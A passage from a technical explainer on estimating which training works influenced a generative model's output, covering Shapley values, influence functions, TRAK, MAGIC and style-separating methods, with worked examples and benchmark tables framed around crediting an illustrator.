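The shares add up to the full score of 60. Leave-one-out would give the photographer 60, the illustrator 10 and the imitator 4, for a total of 74. The Shapley value also gives duplicates a fairer share. If the 100 copies of the poster count as separate contributors and the rest of the data is held fixed, each copy receives 0.88 points out of the 88 for output A, instead of 0.1.

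The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total. If swapping one contributor for another never changes a group's score, the two must receive equal shares. A contributor who never changes the score must receive nothing. A contributor's share for two outputs together must equal the sum of the shares for each.

These conditions are reasonable, but they don't account for history. The rule gives every order the same weight, although the imitator could not have imitated the illustrator before she developed her style. In the order that puts the photographer first and the imitator last, the illustrator would receive 46 instead of 11. The result also depends on who counts as a contributor. If everyone takes the model's ability to draw for granted and divides only the remaining 50 points, the illustrator receives 28 and the imitator 22. The Shapley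 value can't determine whether the photographer, or a 19th-century poster artist, should have a share.

The Shapley value also requires a score for every possible combination of contributors. Three creators have 8 combinations, counting the empty one, while 20 have more than a million. Researchers already apply the Shapley value to training data, and some royalty proposals build on it, but nobody could retrain a model for every combination of thousands of artists.

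## How influence is estimated and how accurate the estimates are

Retraining a model for every artist is impractical, so researchers estimate what the result would be. Most of their methods take one trained model and calculate how it would change if a training work had counted slightly less.

### The influence function

The influence function is a statistical tool from the 1970s, which Koh and Liang applied to neural networks in 2017. Each training work i gets a weight wᵢ that multiplies its loss. In ordinary training every weight is 1, and setting a weight to 0 removes the work. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the weighted total

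w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … + wₙLₙ(θ)

where Lᵢ is the loss on work i. At the minimum, the gradients balance:

w₁∇L₁(θ) + w₂∇L₂(θ) + … + wₙ∇Lₙ(θ) = 0

A small change in wᵢ upsets this balance, and θ has to move to restore it. Differentiating the equation with respect to wᵢ, with the weights at 1, shows how far:

∇Lᵢ + H · dθ/dwᵢ = 0, so dθ/dwᵢ = −H⁻¹∇Lᵢ

H is the curvature, a table of how fast each entry of the total gradient changes as each parameter changes. The parameters move further where the curvature is lower, because the loss is flatter there.

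What matters is the effect on an output y. If L_y is the model's loss on that output, its gradient ∇L_y converts a movement of the parameters into a change in the loss. Removing work i lowers its weight by 1, which gives

estimated influence of i on y = ∇L_yᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ

The raised T means the program multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. As with retraining, a positive number means the work helped the model account for the output.

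A model with one parameter, θ, illustrates the estimate's error. Its training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the loss for each number x is ½(θ − x)². Training sets θ to their mean, 3. The gradient for the 6 is then 3 − 6 = −3. Each number adds 1 to the curvature, so H is 3, and the estimated change in θ from removing the 6 is −3/3 = −1. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives θ = 1.5, so the true change is −1.5.

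The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature of all three numbers, when only two remain after the removal. Dividing by 2 instead of 3 gives the right answer. For the other two numbers, the formula gives changes of +2/3 and +1/3, and the true changes are +1 and +1/2. All three estimates are two-thirds of the true change, so they still rank the numbers correctly. With a million numbers, the error would be about one part in a million.

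### Where neural networks depart from the theory

The derivation of the influence function assumes that training ends at the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) points out that the influence function is accurate and easy to compute in such cases, which include linear regression. But a neural network's loss has many low points, and developers usually stop training before the model reaches any of them.

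Stopping training early can make the formula's estimate very inaccurate. Suppose training on 1, 2 and 6 starts from θ = 0 and takes a single step of size 0.1. The result is θ = 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 6) = 0.9. Without the 6 it would have been 0.3, so removing the 6 changes θ by −0.6. The formula gives (0.9 − 6)/3 = −1.7, nearly three times the true change, because the formula is for a model that has finished training.

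The curvature matrix of a neural network is also too large to store. It has an entry for every pair of parameters, so a network with 10 million parameters, small by current standards, would need 100 trillion entries, which would take up about 400 terabytes.

A method called EK-FAC makes the calculation affordable by treating each layer of the network separately and exploiting the structure of its gradient. In a simple layer, the gradient is the product of two much shorter lists: the layer's inputs, a, and the gradient at its outputs, b. The method approximates the layer's curvature with one matrix A for the inputs and another, B, for the output gradients. Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, write the layer's contribution to the influence as

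(a_yᵀ A⁻¹ aᵢ) × (b_yᵀ B⁻¹ bᵢ)

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have a trillion entries, while the K-FAC factors A and B have a million each. EK-FAC adds a correction to how strongly the loss curves in each direction. *Usable XAI* (2024) describes how to save more computation by calculating the part that depends on the output, ∇L_yᵀH⁻¹, once and reusing it for every training work.

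*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) introduced EK-FAC for this purpose and was the first work to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. The researchers checked their estimates against a proxy instead of retraining. The proxy describes how a trained model would change if further training moved it away from one example while keeping it close to its current state. The researchers warn that their results concern models before fine-tuning. The estimates show which texts helped make a response possible, but not why a fine-tuned assistant gave that response rather than another.

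LoGra uses fewer computing resources by compressing the gradients. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024) introduced it as a possible way to credit or pay the people whose texts train language models. LoGra shrinks a and b separately before multiplying them, so the program never builds the full gradient. Shrinking each list from 1,000 numbers to 64, for example, would reduce the layer's gradient from a million numbers to 4,096. In the paper's tests, LoGra was about as accurate as methods that use more computing resources, and it could handle models with billions of parameters.

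### TRAK

*TRAK* (2023) replaces the network with a linear model, for which the effect of removing an example has a known formula. For a classifier, the method has four steps:

1. **Linearise.** Near its trained parameters, treat the network's output as a linear function of those parameters. The gradient of each training example then plays the part of its input features.
2. **Project.** Multiply every gradient by the same random matrix, which shrinks it to a few thousand numbers while roughly preserving how the gradients compare with one another.
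3. **Solve the regression.** Let φ(y) and φ(zᵢ) be the shrunken gradients of the output and of training example i, and let Φ be a table with one such gradient per training example. Let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to the right answer for example i. The estimated effect of the example is φ(y)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(zᵢ) × (1 − pᵢ).
4. **Average.** Repeat the steps for several models, each trained on a different random half of the data.

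In the final score, the two parts are averaged separately:

score of i for y = [average of φ(y)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(zᵢ)] × [average of (1 − pᵢ)]

The first part has the same form as the influence function, with ΦᵀΦ in place of the curvature. The second part gives less weight to examples that the models already get right. The exact formula for a linear model also divides by 1 − h, where h measures how much an example affects the model's fit to that same example. For the 6 in the earlier example, h is 1/3, and dividing −1 by 2/3 gives the correct −1.5. TRAK leaves out this correction because h is usually tiny in a large collection.

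In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) shrank each gradient to 20,480 numbers when they applied TRAK to the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10. At four bytes per number, those gradients would take about 4 gigabytes per model, compared with about 2,000 gigabytes for the full gradients of a network with 10 million parameters.

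### Versions for image generators

An image generator has no right answer to compare its output with, as a classifier does, so researchers have to choose another number to differentiate. The obvious choice is the training loss, which is the model's error in estimating noise, averaged over many noise levels. Journey-TRAK attributes individual steps of the denoising process instead of only the finished picture. D-TRAK replaces the loss with the squared size of the network's output, which often works better, although the derivation gives no reason to choose it. DAS starts from the difference between the model's noise estimates with and without a training work, and it keeps the corrections for error and for h.

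Liu and colleagues propose a related method, TID, which uses the sum of the network's outputs. It adds the same noise to the generated picture and to each training picture before comparing their gradients. When they used separate noise for each picture, accuracy fell by 9.2 percent, because the comparison partly reflected differences in the noise.

Another approach works backwards, by making the model forget the generated picture and checking which training pictures it forgets as well. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, describe this kind of unlearning in two steps. The program first changes the parameters to raise the loss on the output y:

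θ′ = θ + (α/N) F⁻¹ ∇L_y

Here α sets the size of the step, N is the number of training pictures, and F is a stand-in for the curvature that limits damage to everything else the model has learned. The score of training picture i is the resulting rise in its own loss:

score of i for y = Lᵢ(θ′) − Lᵢ(θ)

For a very small step, this is (α/N) ∇Lᵢᵀ F⁻¹ ∇L_y, the same product of gradients and inverse curvature as in the influence function. Unlike the influence function, this method measures each training picture's loss directly and doesn't need its gradient. Wang and colleagues improved an earlier version of the method by using EK-FAC for F. Processing one output still took 2.28 hours for a model trained on about 100,000 pictures, because the program had to run the model on all of them.

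They then generated 5,000 pictures, used the slow method to rank each picture's 10,000 nearest neighbours in the training set, and trained an embedding to reproduce those rankings. Attribution then becomes a search for the nearest embeddings, which took 18.7 milliseconds in their smaller experiment. They report answers within a few seconds overall. Unlike an ordinary similarity search, this one uses an embedding that has learned which features go with influence, although it repeats any mistakes the slow method makes.

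The fast version also learns only the order of the training images, so it doesn't show how much each one influenced the output. For output A, the copies of the festival poster should rank first, because the model could not have produced the picture without them. For output C, the bowl of apples, some photograph will also rank first, although removing it would change almost nothing. The ranking doesn't distinguish between these two cases, so it isn't enough for anyone who wants to pay in proportion to influence.

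### Testing the estimates by retraining

The most direct test of a method is to remove the works it ranks highest, retrain the model, and check whether the retrained model still fits the output as well. Wang and colleagues did this for 110 generated pictures. The table shows the average rise in the loss on the generated picture, in thousandths, and the time and storage each method needed. DINO is a general-purpose image embedding used for ordinary similarity search.

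| Method | Time per output | Storage | 500 pictures removed | 4,000 pictures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | – | – | 3.51 | 3.47 |
| DINO similarity search | 11.6 milliseconds | 354 MB | 4.76 | 8.06 |
| Journey-TRAK | 3.64 minutes | 290 GB | 4.44 | 5.72 |
| TRAK | 3.76 minutes | 290 GB | 5.18 | 7.05 |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 seconds | 30 GB | 5.44 | 9.59 |
| Unlearning with EK-FAC | 2.28 hours | 1.9 GB | 5.83 | 10.70 |
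| Fast version of unlearning | 18.7 milliseconds | 354 MB | 5.28 | 9.35 |

Every method found pictures that mattered more than random ones. Unlearning did best, and its fast version kept most of the advantage. But in the test that removed 4,000 pictures, ordinary similarity search did better than TRAK, even though TRAK is derived from the theory of influence.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on three collections, including one of artworks. For each output, they removed the 2 percent of training pictures that each method ranked highest, retrained the model, and generated the picture again from the same starting noise. They compared the resulting change with the change after removing an equal number of random pictures. A method's score is the share of comparisons in which the picture changed more when the method had chosen what to remove, so a score of 0.5 is no better than random removal.

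| Method | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ArtBench-10 (artworks) | MS-COCO (captioned photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO similarity search | 0.631 | 0.567 | 0.731 |
| D-TRAK | 0.671 | 0.720 | 0.711 |
| DAS | 0.762 | 0.804 | 0.733 |
| MUCS (unlearning) | 0.870 | 0.850 | 0.738 |
| TID | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.783 |
| TIDE (fast version of TID) | 0.858 | 0.850 | 0.748 |

On the artworks, similarity search did barely better than chance, and TID did far better. On the captioned photographs, similarity search did as well as DAS and nearly as well as MUCS. A weakness of the test is that each retraining removed the top-ranked pictures for all the outputs together, so an output may have changed because of pictures removed for a different output.

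### The linear datamodeling score

Removing only the top-ranked works does not test the rest of a method's scores. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) does, and it has become the standard measure. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, often half of it each time, and train a model on every subset. The method's prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the works in it. The LDS is then

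LDS = rank correlation between the predicted and the measured effects across the subsets

A score of 1 means that the method puts the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means that its order is unrelated to the true one. Researchers usually average the LDS over many outputs.

A high LDS does not show that a method gets the amounts right. For example, removing one number from 1, 2 and 6 leaves three possible pairs. The influence function predicts that the mean will change by −1, +1/3 and +2/3 for these pairs, while the true changes are −1.5, +1/2 and +1. The LDS is a perfect 1 because the predictions are in the right order, even though each is a third too small.

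Training on random subsets is also a poor way to estimate the effect of removing one artist. If each subset contains half of the training data, it will include about 100 of the illustrator's 200 pictures. Almost no subset will leave out all 200, which is the case she cares about.

*Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) compares four methods on GPT-2, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They retrained it 400 times and averaged the results over 50 test passages.

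| Method | How it works | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through the whole training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | Divides the run into a few segments and approximates each | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | Applies the influence function to the finished model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | Applies the influence function with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

Scores from different experiments are hard to compare. For example, Vary and colleagues obtained 0.464 for EK-FAC, also with GPT-2 and Wikipedia text, but they averaged the method over ten models and used five training runs for each subset.

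For models too large to retrain many times, researchers can plant facts in the training data and test whether a method finds the documents that state them. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses invented facts, so that the model could not have learned them anywhere else. Methods did worse when the collection contained redundant documents or documents that only looked relevant. Both are common in real collections, which contain copies and imitations.

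### MAGIC

MAGIC does not assume that training has finished. Ilyas and Engstrom fix every random choice, such as the starting parameters and the order of the examples, so that the same example weights always produce the same model. Each training step is then a known calculation. Starting from the output, the program works back through the steps and adds up how much each example's weight affected the result. In the case where training on 1, 2 and 6 stopped after one step, this gives the exact change from removing the 6, which is −0.6.

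With 1 percent of the training data removed, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96 on an image classifier, while existing methods reached about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, it reached 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the change. The predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were so far off in size that Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to fit them on the same plot.

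*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher scores for a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories. MAGIC's LDS was above 0.99 with either 1 or 5 percent of the passages removed. On an image classifier trained from scratch, it was 0.91 with 1 percent of the data removed and 0.78 with 5 percent. The method still uses a linear approximation around the original training set, so it becomes less accurate as more data is removed.

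Quirke and colleagues applied MAGIC to a language model with 7 billion parameters after fine-tuning it on 130 million tokens, mostly about biology. They removed the 10 percent of tokens that MAGIC rated most influential for a biosecurity test and trained again. The loss on the test rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed random tokens.

These results show that accurate attribution is possible, but under restrictive conditions. Attributing each output takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights must not change the result erratically, and many standard training procedures are not. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest training for a few hundred steps first and attributing only what the model learns afterwards, which leaves out the data from those early steps. None of these tests involved an image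 generator.

Fine-tuning is the most promising setting for estimating influence. If someone repeated Kalu's training run with fixed random choices, a method like MAGIC might show which of Mengert's 32 illustrations most influenced a picture. It could not trace what the model had learned from other people's work in its original training.

Chen and colleagues also tried to share the computation across many outputs. One backward pass can process a mixture of outputs as easily as a single one, and their method, SPELL, chooses the mixtures and estimates the individual scores from the results. For 500 outputs and 100 passes, its LDS was 0.45 on the image classifier and 0.55 on the language model with 1 percent removed. SPELL scored well below MAGIC but used a fifth as many passes. A related method, MAGE, estimated the sizes of the influences more accurately than SPELL but had a lower LDS in both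 experiments. MAGE concentrates on the outputs with the largest influences, while the LDS counts every output equally.

### Noise from random seeds

Training runs differ by chance because the random seed sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. Ilyas and Engstrom divide the error of any attribution method into a part that a better method could remove and a part that comes from this randomness. No method can predict the second part from the data.

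Vary and colleagues measured the effect of the random seed by dividing the variation between runs on the same subset of the training data by the variation between subsets. This ratio, λ, was 0.19 and 0.39 in two experiments with language models, but 3.43 in the experiment with CIFAR-10, where the seed mattered more than three times as much as the choice of training data.

This noise also makes attribution methods look worse than they are. If researchers average R training runs for each subset, the correlation they observe is

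observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

With λ at 3.43, a method with a true correlation of 0.60 would appear to have a correlation of 0.29 after one run per subset and 0.46 after five. Vary and colleagues therefore train two models per subset, estimate the noise from the difference between them, and correct for it. This reproduced the usual five-run scores with two to five times fewer retrainings. The correction makes it possible to judge a method more fairly, but not to identify which works influenced a particular model.

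Researchers have also redefined influence to account for chance in training. In a distributional definition, a work's influence is the shift it causes in the range of models that repeated training could produce. In a Bayesian definition, the trained model is one draw from that range, so every influence has an average and a margin of uncertainty. Nguyen, Seo and Oh used the Bayesian approach in 2023 and found that the variation due to chance was often larger than the influence of a single example. They concluded that attribution is reliable only for the few pairs of examples and predictions where the effect persists across training runs.

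MAGIC removes the uncertainty by fixing the seed, but its estimates then apply to one model and not to training in general. That is the right measure if the illustrator claims that this particular model produced output B because of her pictures. If she claims that training on her pictures makes such outputs more likely, the average over many runs is better evidence.

### Works with unusually large gradients

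The influence function multiplies gradients, so a training work with a very large gradient can receive a high score for almost any output. Suppose, ignoring curvature, that an output and one of the illustrator's pictures both have the gradient (1, 0), which gives a dot product of 1. An unrelated, badly learned picture with a gradient of (3, 20) has a dot product of 3 with the output and ranks above hers, although its gradient is nearly perpendicular to the output's.

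Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, build on earlier evidence that such outliers can dominate influence estimates for language models. They argue that scores shift towards works the model has learned less well, because training shrinks the gradients of works it has learned thoroughly. If so, a gradient-based method could give a memorised work a low score. The model already reproduces the festival poster almost perfectly, so the poster's gradient may be close to zero, even though the poster is the obvious source of output A.

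The usual remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. In the example, the illustrator's picture would then score 1 and the unrelated one about 0.15. Liu and colleagues found that this improves rankings, raising TID's average score on CIFAR-10 from 0.783 to 0.835.

But the length of a gradient is also part of a work's true effect. Among 1, 2 and 6, the 6 has the largest effect on the mean because it has the longest gradient. Ignoring the length can therefore improve the ranking while making the estimate of how much each work contributed worse.

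### Groups of works

Most methods estimate a catalogue's influence by adding up the scores of its works. The sum can be wrong when works are duplicates or imitations, but also in a model as simple as a mean. Removing 6 from the numbers 1, 2 and 6 changes their mean by −1.5, and removing only 2 changes it by +0.5, so the sum is −1. Removing both changes the mean by −2.

Koh, Ang, Teo and Liang found in 2019 that the summed estimates for groups correlated surprisingly well with the true effects, although the sums could differ greatly from those effects in size. Sums may therefore be good enough to decide which of several catalogues mattered most, but not how much each one mattered.

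When works can replace one another, influence estimates may fail even to rank them. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data, which can be adapted to pictures. Suppose groups 1 and 2 each teach a model to draw foxes, groups 3 and 4 each teach it the illustrator's style, and the model needs at least one group of each kind to draw a fox in her style. All four groups have a leave-one-out influence of zero because removing any single group changes nothing, even though removing groups 1 and 2 together would make the picture impossible.

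The Shapley value would give each group a quarter of the credit, because their roles are symmetrical. Adding these shares predicts the same result from groups 1 and 2 as from groups 1 and 3, but the first pair fails completely and the second succeeds. No list of individual scores can capture this difference if the program just adds them. The paper finds that models that directly predict the effect of a whole subset preserve more of these joint effects.

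*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores a subset of the training data by how much more uncertain the model becomes about an output when the subset is missing. For a single example, this measure agrees with ordinary influence scores. For larger subsets, it gives higher scores to varied works than to repeated ones, because a second copy of a work adds little information to the first. This would keep the 100 copies of the poster from filling the first 100 places in a list of sources.

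Treating an artist's whole catalogue as one unit avoids adding up scores for the individual works, but it does not settle how to divide a joint contribution between the illustrator and her imitators.

### Cost and access at full scale

Wang and colleagues note that image services typically charge 5 to 10 cents per picture, while existing attribution methods could cost far more per picture. In their experiment, even D-TRAK took more than twice as long to attribute a picture as the model took to generate it. If storage and computing time grew in proportion to the training set, TRAK's stored gradients for two billion pictures would fill about 5.8 million gigabytes, and unlearning would occupy one graphics card for about five years per output.

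The fast version would need only about 7,000 gigabytes for the same collection. However, it must be trained on examples from the slow method, and for Stable Diffusion the researchers could feasibly run that method only on the 100,000 training pictures closest to each output in CLIP's embedding. This shortlist might leave out influential pictures that look nothing like the output, such as the sports photographs behind the bent arm.

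The accuracy of attribution at this scale is also largely unknown. Wang and colleagues tested their method on Stable Diffusion only by comparing its rankings with those of the slow method, because repeated retraining would have been too expensive. The strong LDS results come from small models or from fine-tuning.

Most of the methods also require the model's parameters and all of its training works. MAGIC and SOURCE need records from the training run as well. Quirke and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models such as Llama publish only the finished parameters, so outsiders can use these two methods only to study fine-tuning they did themselves.

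*Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* describes a method that requires the training set but not the model's parameters. The method cuts the generated image and the training images into small patches. For each generated patch, it divides credit among the training patches, giving the most to the closest ones. It compares patches at full and reduced resolution to cover both fine texture and larger shapes. Its reported accuracy is close to that of gradient-based methods.

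With most methods, the illustrator can therefore estimate her influence on output B only if the developer gives her or an auditor access to the model and its training set.

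## Tracing the style and the content of one output separately

If the developer gives the illustrator that access, most of the methods she could use will give each training work a single score for the whole of output B. The model probably learned the style from her pictures, while the bent arm may come from sports photographs, and a single score does not show which work contributed the style and which the arm. Several research groups have tried to separate style from subject, and to check their results they need outputs whose sources they already know.

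### Outputs with known sources

Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, fine-tuned a trained image generator on one or a few exemplars of an object or a style, then generated new pictures with it. The exemplars must have influenced those pictures, because the model had just trained on them. An attribution method does well on this test if it ranks the exemplars above the other training images. Kalu's model would fit the test, with Mengert's 32 illustrations as the exemplars.

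Wang and colleagues also trained general-purpose embeddings such as CLIP and DINO on these examples to improve their attribution. *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (2024) compared these embeddings with an early version of the method that unlearns the generated picture. The two did equally well on objects, although only the embeddings had been trained on the benchmark. Unlearning did much better on artists' styles. The embeddings sometimes confused pictures related to the output's object with pictures related to its style.

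After fine-tuning, the exemplars influence the output far more than one picture among billions would. The benchmark also doesn't show which of the original training images contributed to the output. The 2024 paper concedes that the results may not carry over to larger training sets, but calls the benchmark the only practical test for large text-to-image models at the time.

### Changing one part of the prompt

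Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, consider a generated pencil drawing of Pikachu. TRAK tends to trace it to other pencil drawings, although the company that owns Pikachu would care about the character. Concept-TRAK isolates the character by running the model on the same noisy picture with two prompts:

concept direction = noise estimate for "pencil drawing of Pikachu" − noise estimate for "pencil drawing"

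The difference is what the word "Pikachu" adds. The method computes the gradient that would push the model further in that direction. For each training picture i, it also computes the gradient that would steer the model towards producing that picture. It then combines the two in the same way as the influence function:

score of picture i for the concept = ∇L_conceptᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Lᵢ

A high score means that learning from picture i and strengthening the concept would change the parameters in similar ways. To trace the style instead, one would keep "Pikachu" in the second prompt and leave out "pencil drawing".

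Park and colleagues tested Concept-TRAK on a model trained on red circles, blue circles and blue triangles, but never on a red triangle. When the model draws a red triangle, the colour has to come from the red circles and the shape from the blue triangles. On average, 90 percent of the ten training pictures that Concept-TRAK ranked highest for colour were red, and 80 percent of the ten it ranked highest for shape were triangles. DAS and D-TRAK, which give one ranking for the whole picture, returned only blue triangles.

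In a nearly identical experiment in *Attributing How, Not Just Which* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), D-TRAK did the opposite, almost always finding the right colour but almost never the right shape. A ranking for the whole picture can therefore reflect one feature and not the other, and users can't easily predict which.

Concept-TRAK also did well on Wang and colleagues' benchmark, where the task is to find the exemplars among 100,000 other images. In a test on 48 generated pictures, Park and colleagues started from ordinary TRAK and added the parts of their method one at a time, measuring how often the exemplars ranked in the top ten.

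| Version | Exemplars in the top ten |
|---|---|
| TRAK | 4.0% |
| + gradient for the concept | 26.1% |
| + new gradient for the training pictures | 33.5% |
| + noisy pictures computed without randomness | 56.4% |
| + gradients scaled to equal length at every noise level | 95.5% |

The last two changes account for most of the improvement. They don't depend on concepts, so they might improve ordinary TRAK too.

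The test also favours Concept-TRAK in one respect. Park and colleagues trained only the embedding of a made-up word on the exemplars, without fine-tuning the model, and they identified that word for Concept-TRAK by removing it from the second prompt. The other methods received only the finished picture. The illustrator would have the same advantage if a user had typed her name, but if the user had only described her style, she would have to decide which words to remove.

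Park and colleagues then tried ordinary prompts, such as a cat in the style of graffiti art, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. A vision-language model judged whether each method's top ten training images showed the concept. For cats and dogs in two styles, 93.4 percent of Concept-TRAK's images showed the right animal and 91.9 percent the right style, while the other methods scored below 5 percent on both. For Pikachu and the Simpsons in the styles of Van Gogh and Picasso, Concept-TRAK scored 58.1 percent on both.

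The method did worse on concepts that look alike. For a generated cat, 92.5 percent of the top images showed a cat, but for a jaguar only 18.8 percent showed a jaguar, and some of the rest showed tigers. A search for the sources of the Simpsons returned other cartoon characters. The illustrator would have the same problem, because her pictures and those of her 20 imitators look alike. Also, these tests show only that the method finds pictures of a concept. It searched 100,000 images, a tiny part of what Stable Diffusion trained on, so the pictures from which the model learned to draw a cat may not have been among them.

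### Weighting the parts of the network

Different layers of an image generator affect different aspects of the picture. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, use this to adapt existing methods. They divide the parameters into groups, such as layers, and give each group j a weight:

score = Σ wⱼ × (the part of the ordinary score that comes from group j)

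The right weights aren't known in advance, so the program learns them from an existing method's rankings. It takes a set of generated pictures, finds the training pictures that currently score highest for each, and adjusts the weights so that these stand out more from the rest. For style, it uses pictures generated from prompts that specify a style but no subject or background, so layers that respond consistently to style gain weight. Learning the weights typically takes less than a minute.

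The researchers tested this on 600 pictures, with 20 for each of ten subjects, ten styles and ten backgrounds. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on these pictures and generated new ones that combined one of each, such as a watercolour of the Pokémon character Eevee in a bamboo forest. The table shows how many of D-TRAK's ten highest-ranked training pictures matched each element, for subjects, styles and backgrounds left out when the program learned the weights. Random picks would match each element 3.3 percent of the time.

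| Weights learned for | Match the subject | Match the style | Match the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary D-TRAK) | 19.4% | 61.8% | 17.5% |
| Subject | 50.6% | 30.6% | 18.4% |
| Style | 15.2% | 73.0% | 10.9% |
| Background | 29.8% | 41.4% | 26.6% |

Each set of weights shifts the ranking towards the intended element, but the separation is far from complete. With the background weights, more of the top pictures still match the style than the background. One reason is that each weight applies to a whole layer, and a layer can carry information about several elements. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the weights inherit some biases from the method they start from.

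One advantage of the weights over the other factor-specific methods is that general-purpose weights improved predictions of the effects of retraining. On a collection of artworks in two styles, they raised the linear datamodeling score from 0.184 to 0.222 for TRAK and from 0.305 to 0.316 for DAS. This test did not include the separate weights for subject, style and background.

### Following one factor through the denoising

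Zhang and colleagues' method, CADT, compares pictures by how the network's layers respond while it removes noise. Like Concept-TRAK, it runs the model twice on the same noisy picture, changing only the factor of interest in the prompt. It records how the layers' responses differ between the two runs, and repeats this at several noise levels. The result describes how strongly the network responds to the factor and how that response changes as it removes noise. CADT computes this description for the output and for every training picture, and gives the highest scores to the training pictures whose descriptions are most like the output's.

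The method was designed this way because a single score can hide differences in timing. Training pictures of butterflies were paired so that both had almost the same Concept-TRAK score for a generated butterfly. Within a pair, the network's responses still differed more than random noise alone would explain, so the two pictures may relate to the output in different ways.

The tests of CADT used a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on subsets of ArtBench, a collection of paintings sorted by style. In these tests, the training picture that CADT ranked highest always had the same style as the output, whether the subset had two styles or five.

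Subjects were much harder to trace. For generated cats and dogs in one of five styles, the top-ranked picture had the right style in 90 percent of cases but the right animal in only 30 percent. The other methods never ranked a picture of the right animal first. The test had only 30 usable pictures. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Stable Diffusion had learned what cats and dogs look like before the fine-tuning, which would put the real sources outside the collection they searched. They do not report results for Concept-TRAK in these tests, so it is unclear which of the two methods separates style from subject better.

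CADT's scores measure a kind of resemblance. They compare how the network responds to two pictures and do not estimate what it learned from either, which Zhang and colleagues call a central limitation. When Zhang and colleagues retrained models without the pictures that CADT ranked highest, the models changed more than when the same number of random pictures were removed. This supports a link between the scores and influence, but it does not show that CADT predicts influence better than other methods.

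### Unlearning a whole style

GUDA, the method that Murata and colleagues developed at Sony AI, estimates the influence of a whole group of works, such as the illustrator's catalogue, by unlearning the group instead of retraining without it. For an output y and a group of training works k, the score is

GUDA score = B(y; full model) − B(y; model after unlearning k)

B is the same lower bound on the output's log-probability that the researchers used with retraining. Computing B requires adding noise to the output, and the program uses the same noise for both models so that chance affects them equally.

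The unlearned model has to behave like one that never saw the style. Such a model would still draw something when a prompt described cubist features, probably in a style it did know. GUDA therefore trains a copy of the full model with a loss that has two parts:

loss = forget + 2 × preserve

For the first part of the loss, the program takes a picture in the style to be removed and replaces the style words in its prompt with those of another style, so "dynamic forms, energetic" might become "grayscale, sketchy, soft shading". It picks the replacement at random, with more weight on styles that have similar descriptions. It then trains the copy to respond to the original prompt as the full model responds to the changed one. The second part of the loss keeps the copy's noise estimates for all other styles close to the full model's.

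Unlearning a style took 2,000 training steps, compared with 10,000 for fine-tuning without it. The developer needs to unlearn each style only once and can then attribute a new picture by computing B with each stored model.

Murata and colleagues tested GUDA against the 16 models they had retrained, each without one style, and against ten models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, each without one object class. CIFAR-10 has no prompts, so GUDA trained the model to turn noisy pictures of the removed class into similar pictures from other classes. The table shows how often each method agreed with retraining on the most influential group.

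| Method | 16 styles | 10 CIFAR-10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| GUDA | 45.6% | 72.7% |
| DAS | – | 71.6% |
| CLIP similarity | 33.8% | 66.2% |
| D-TRAK | – | 60.9% |
| TRAK | – | 11.8% |
| Unlearning the output | 4.7% | – |
| Chance | about 6% | 10% |

On styles, GUDA was clearly better than similarity search, but it still disagreed with retraining more than half the time. Some of the disagreement may be due to chance, because the comparison used only one retrained model per style.

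GUDA beat DAS on CIFAR-10 by only about 22 of 2,048 pictures. When the researchers replaced the lower bound with a more direct estimate of the probability, the two methods scored 64.5 and 63.9 percent, and DAS was better at ranking the less influential classes. GUDA was much faster, taking about two hours for all 2,048 pictures, compared with 35 hours for DAS and 208 hours for retraining. The researchers did not test DAS on styles, so it is not known whether GUDA would be more accurate there.

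The 2024 paper's method is the one in the table that unlearns the output rather than the training pictures. Its result of 4.7 percent is surprisingly low, given how well this kind of unlearning did in other retraining tests. Murata and colleagues conclude that scores for individual pictures do not capture the effect of a whole group. The method was also so slow that they scored only 20 of the 400 pictures in each style, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Even so, it took 159 hours for 320 outputs, compared with 9 hours for GUDA.

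### Matching labels and predicting removal

TRAK was barely better than chance in Murata and colleagues' test. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, who found that TRAK's top-ranked picture had the same style as the output in 98.5 percent of cases with two styles and 90.0 percent with five.

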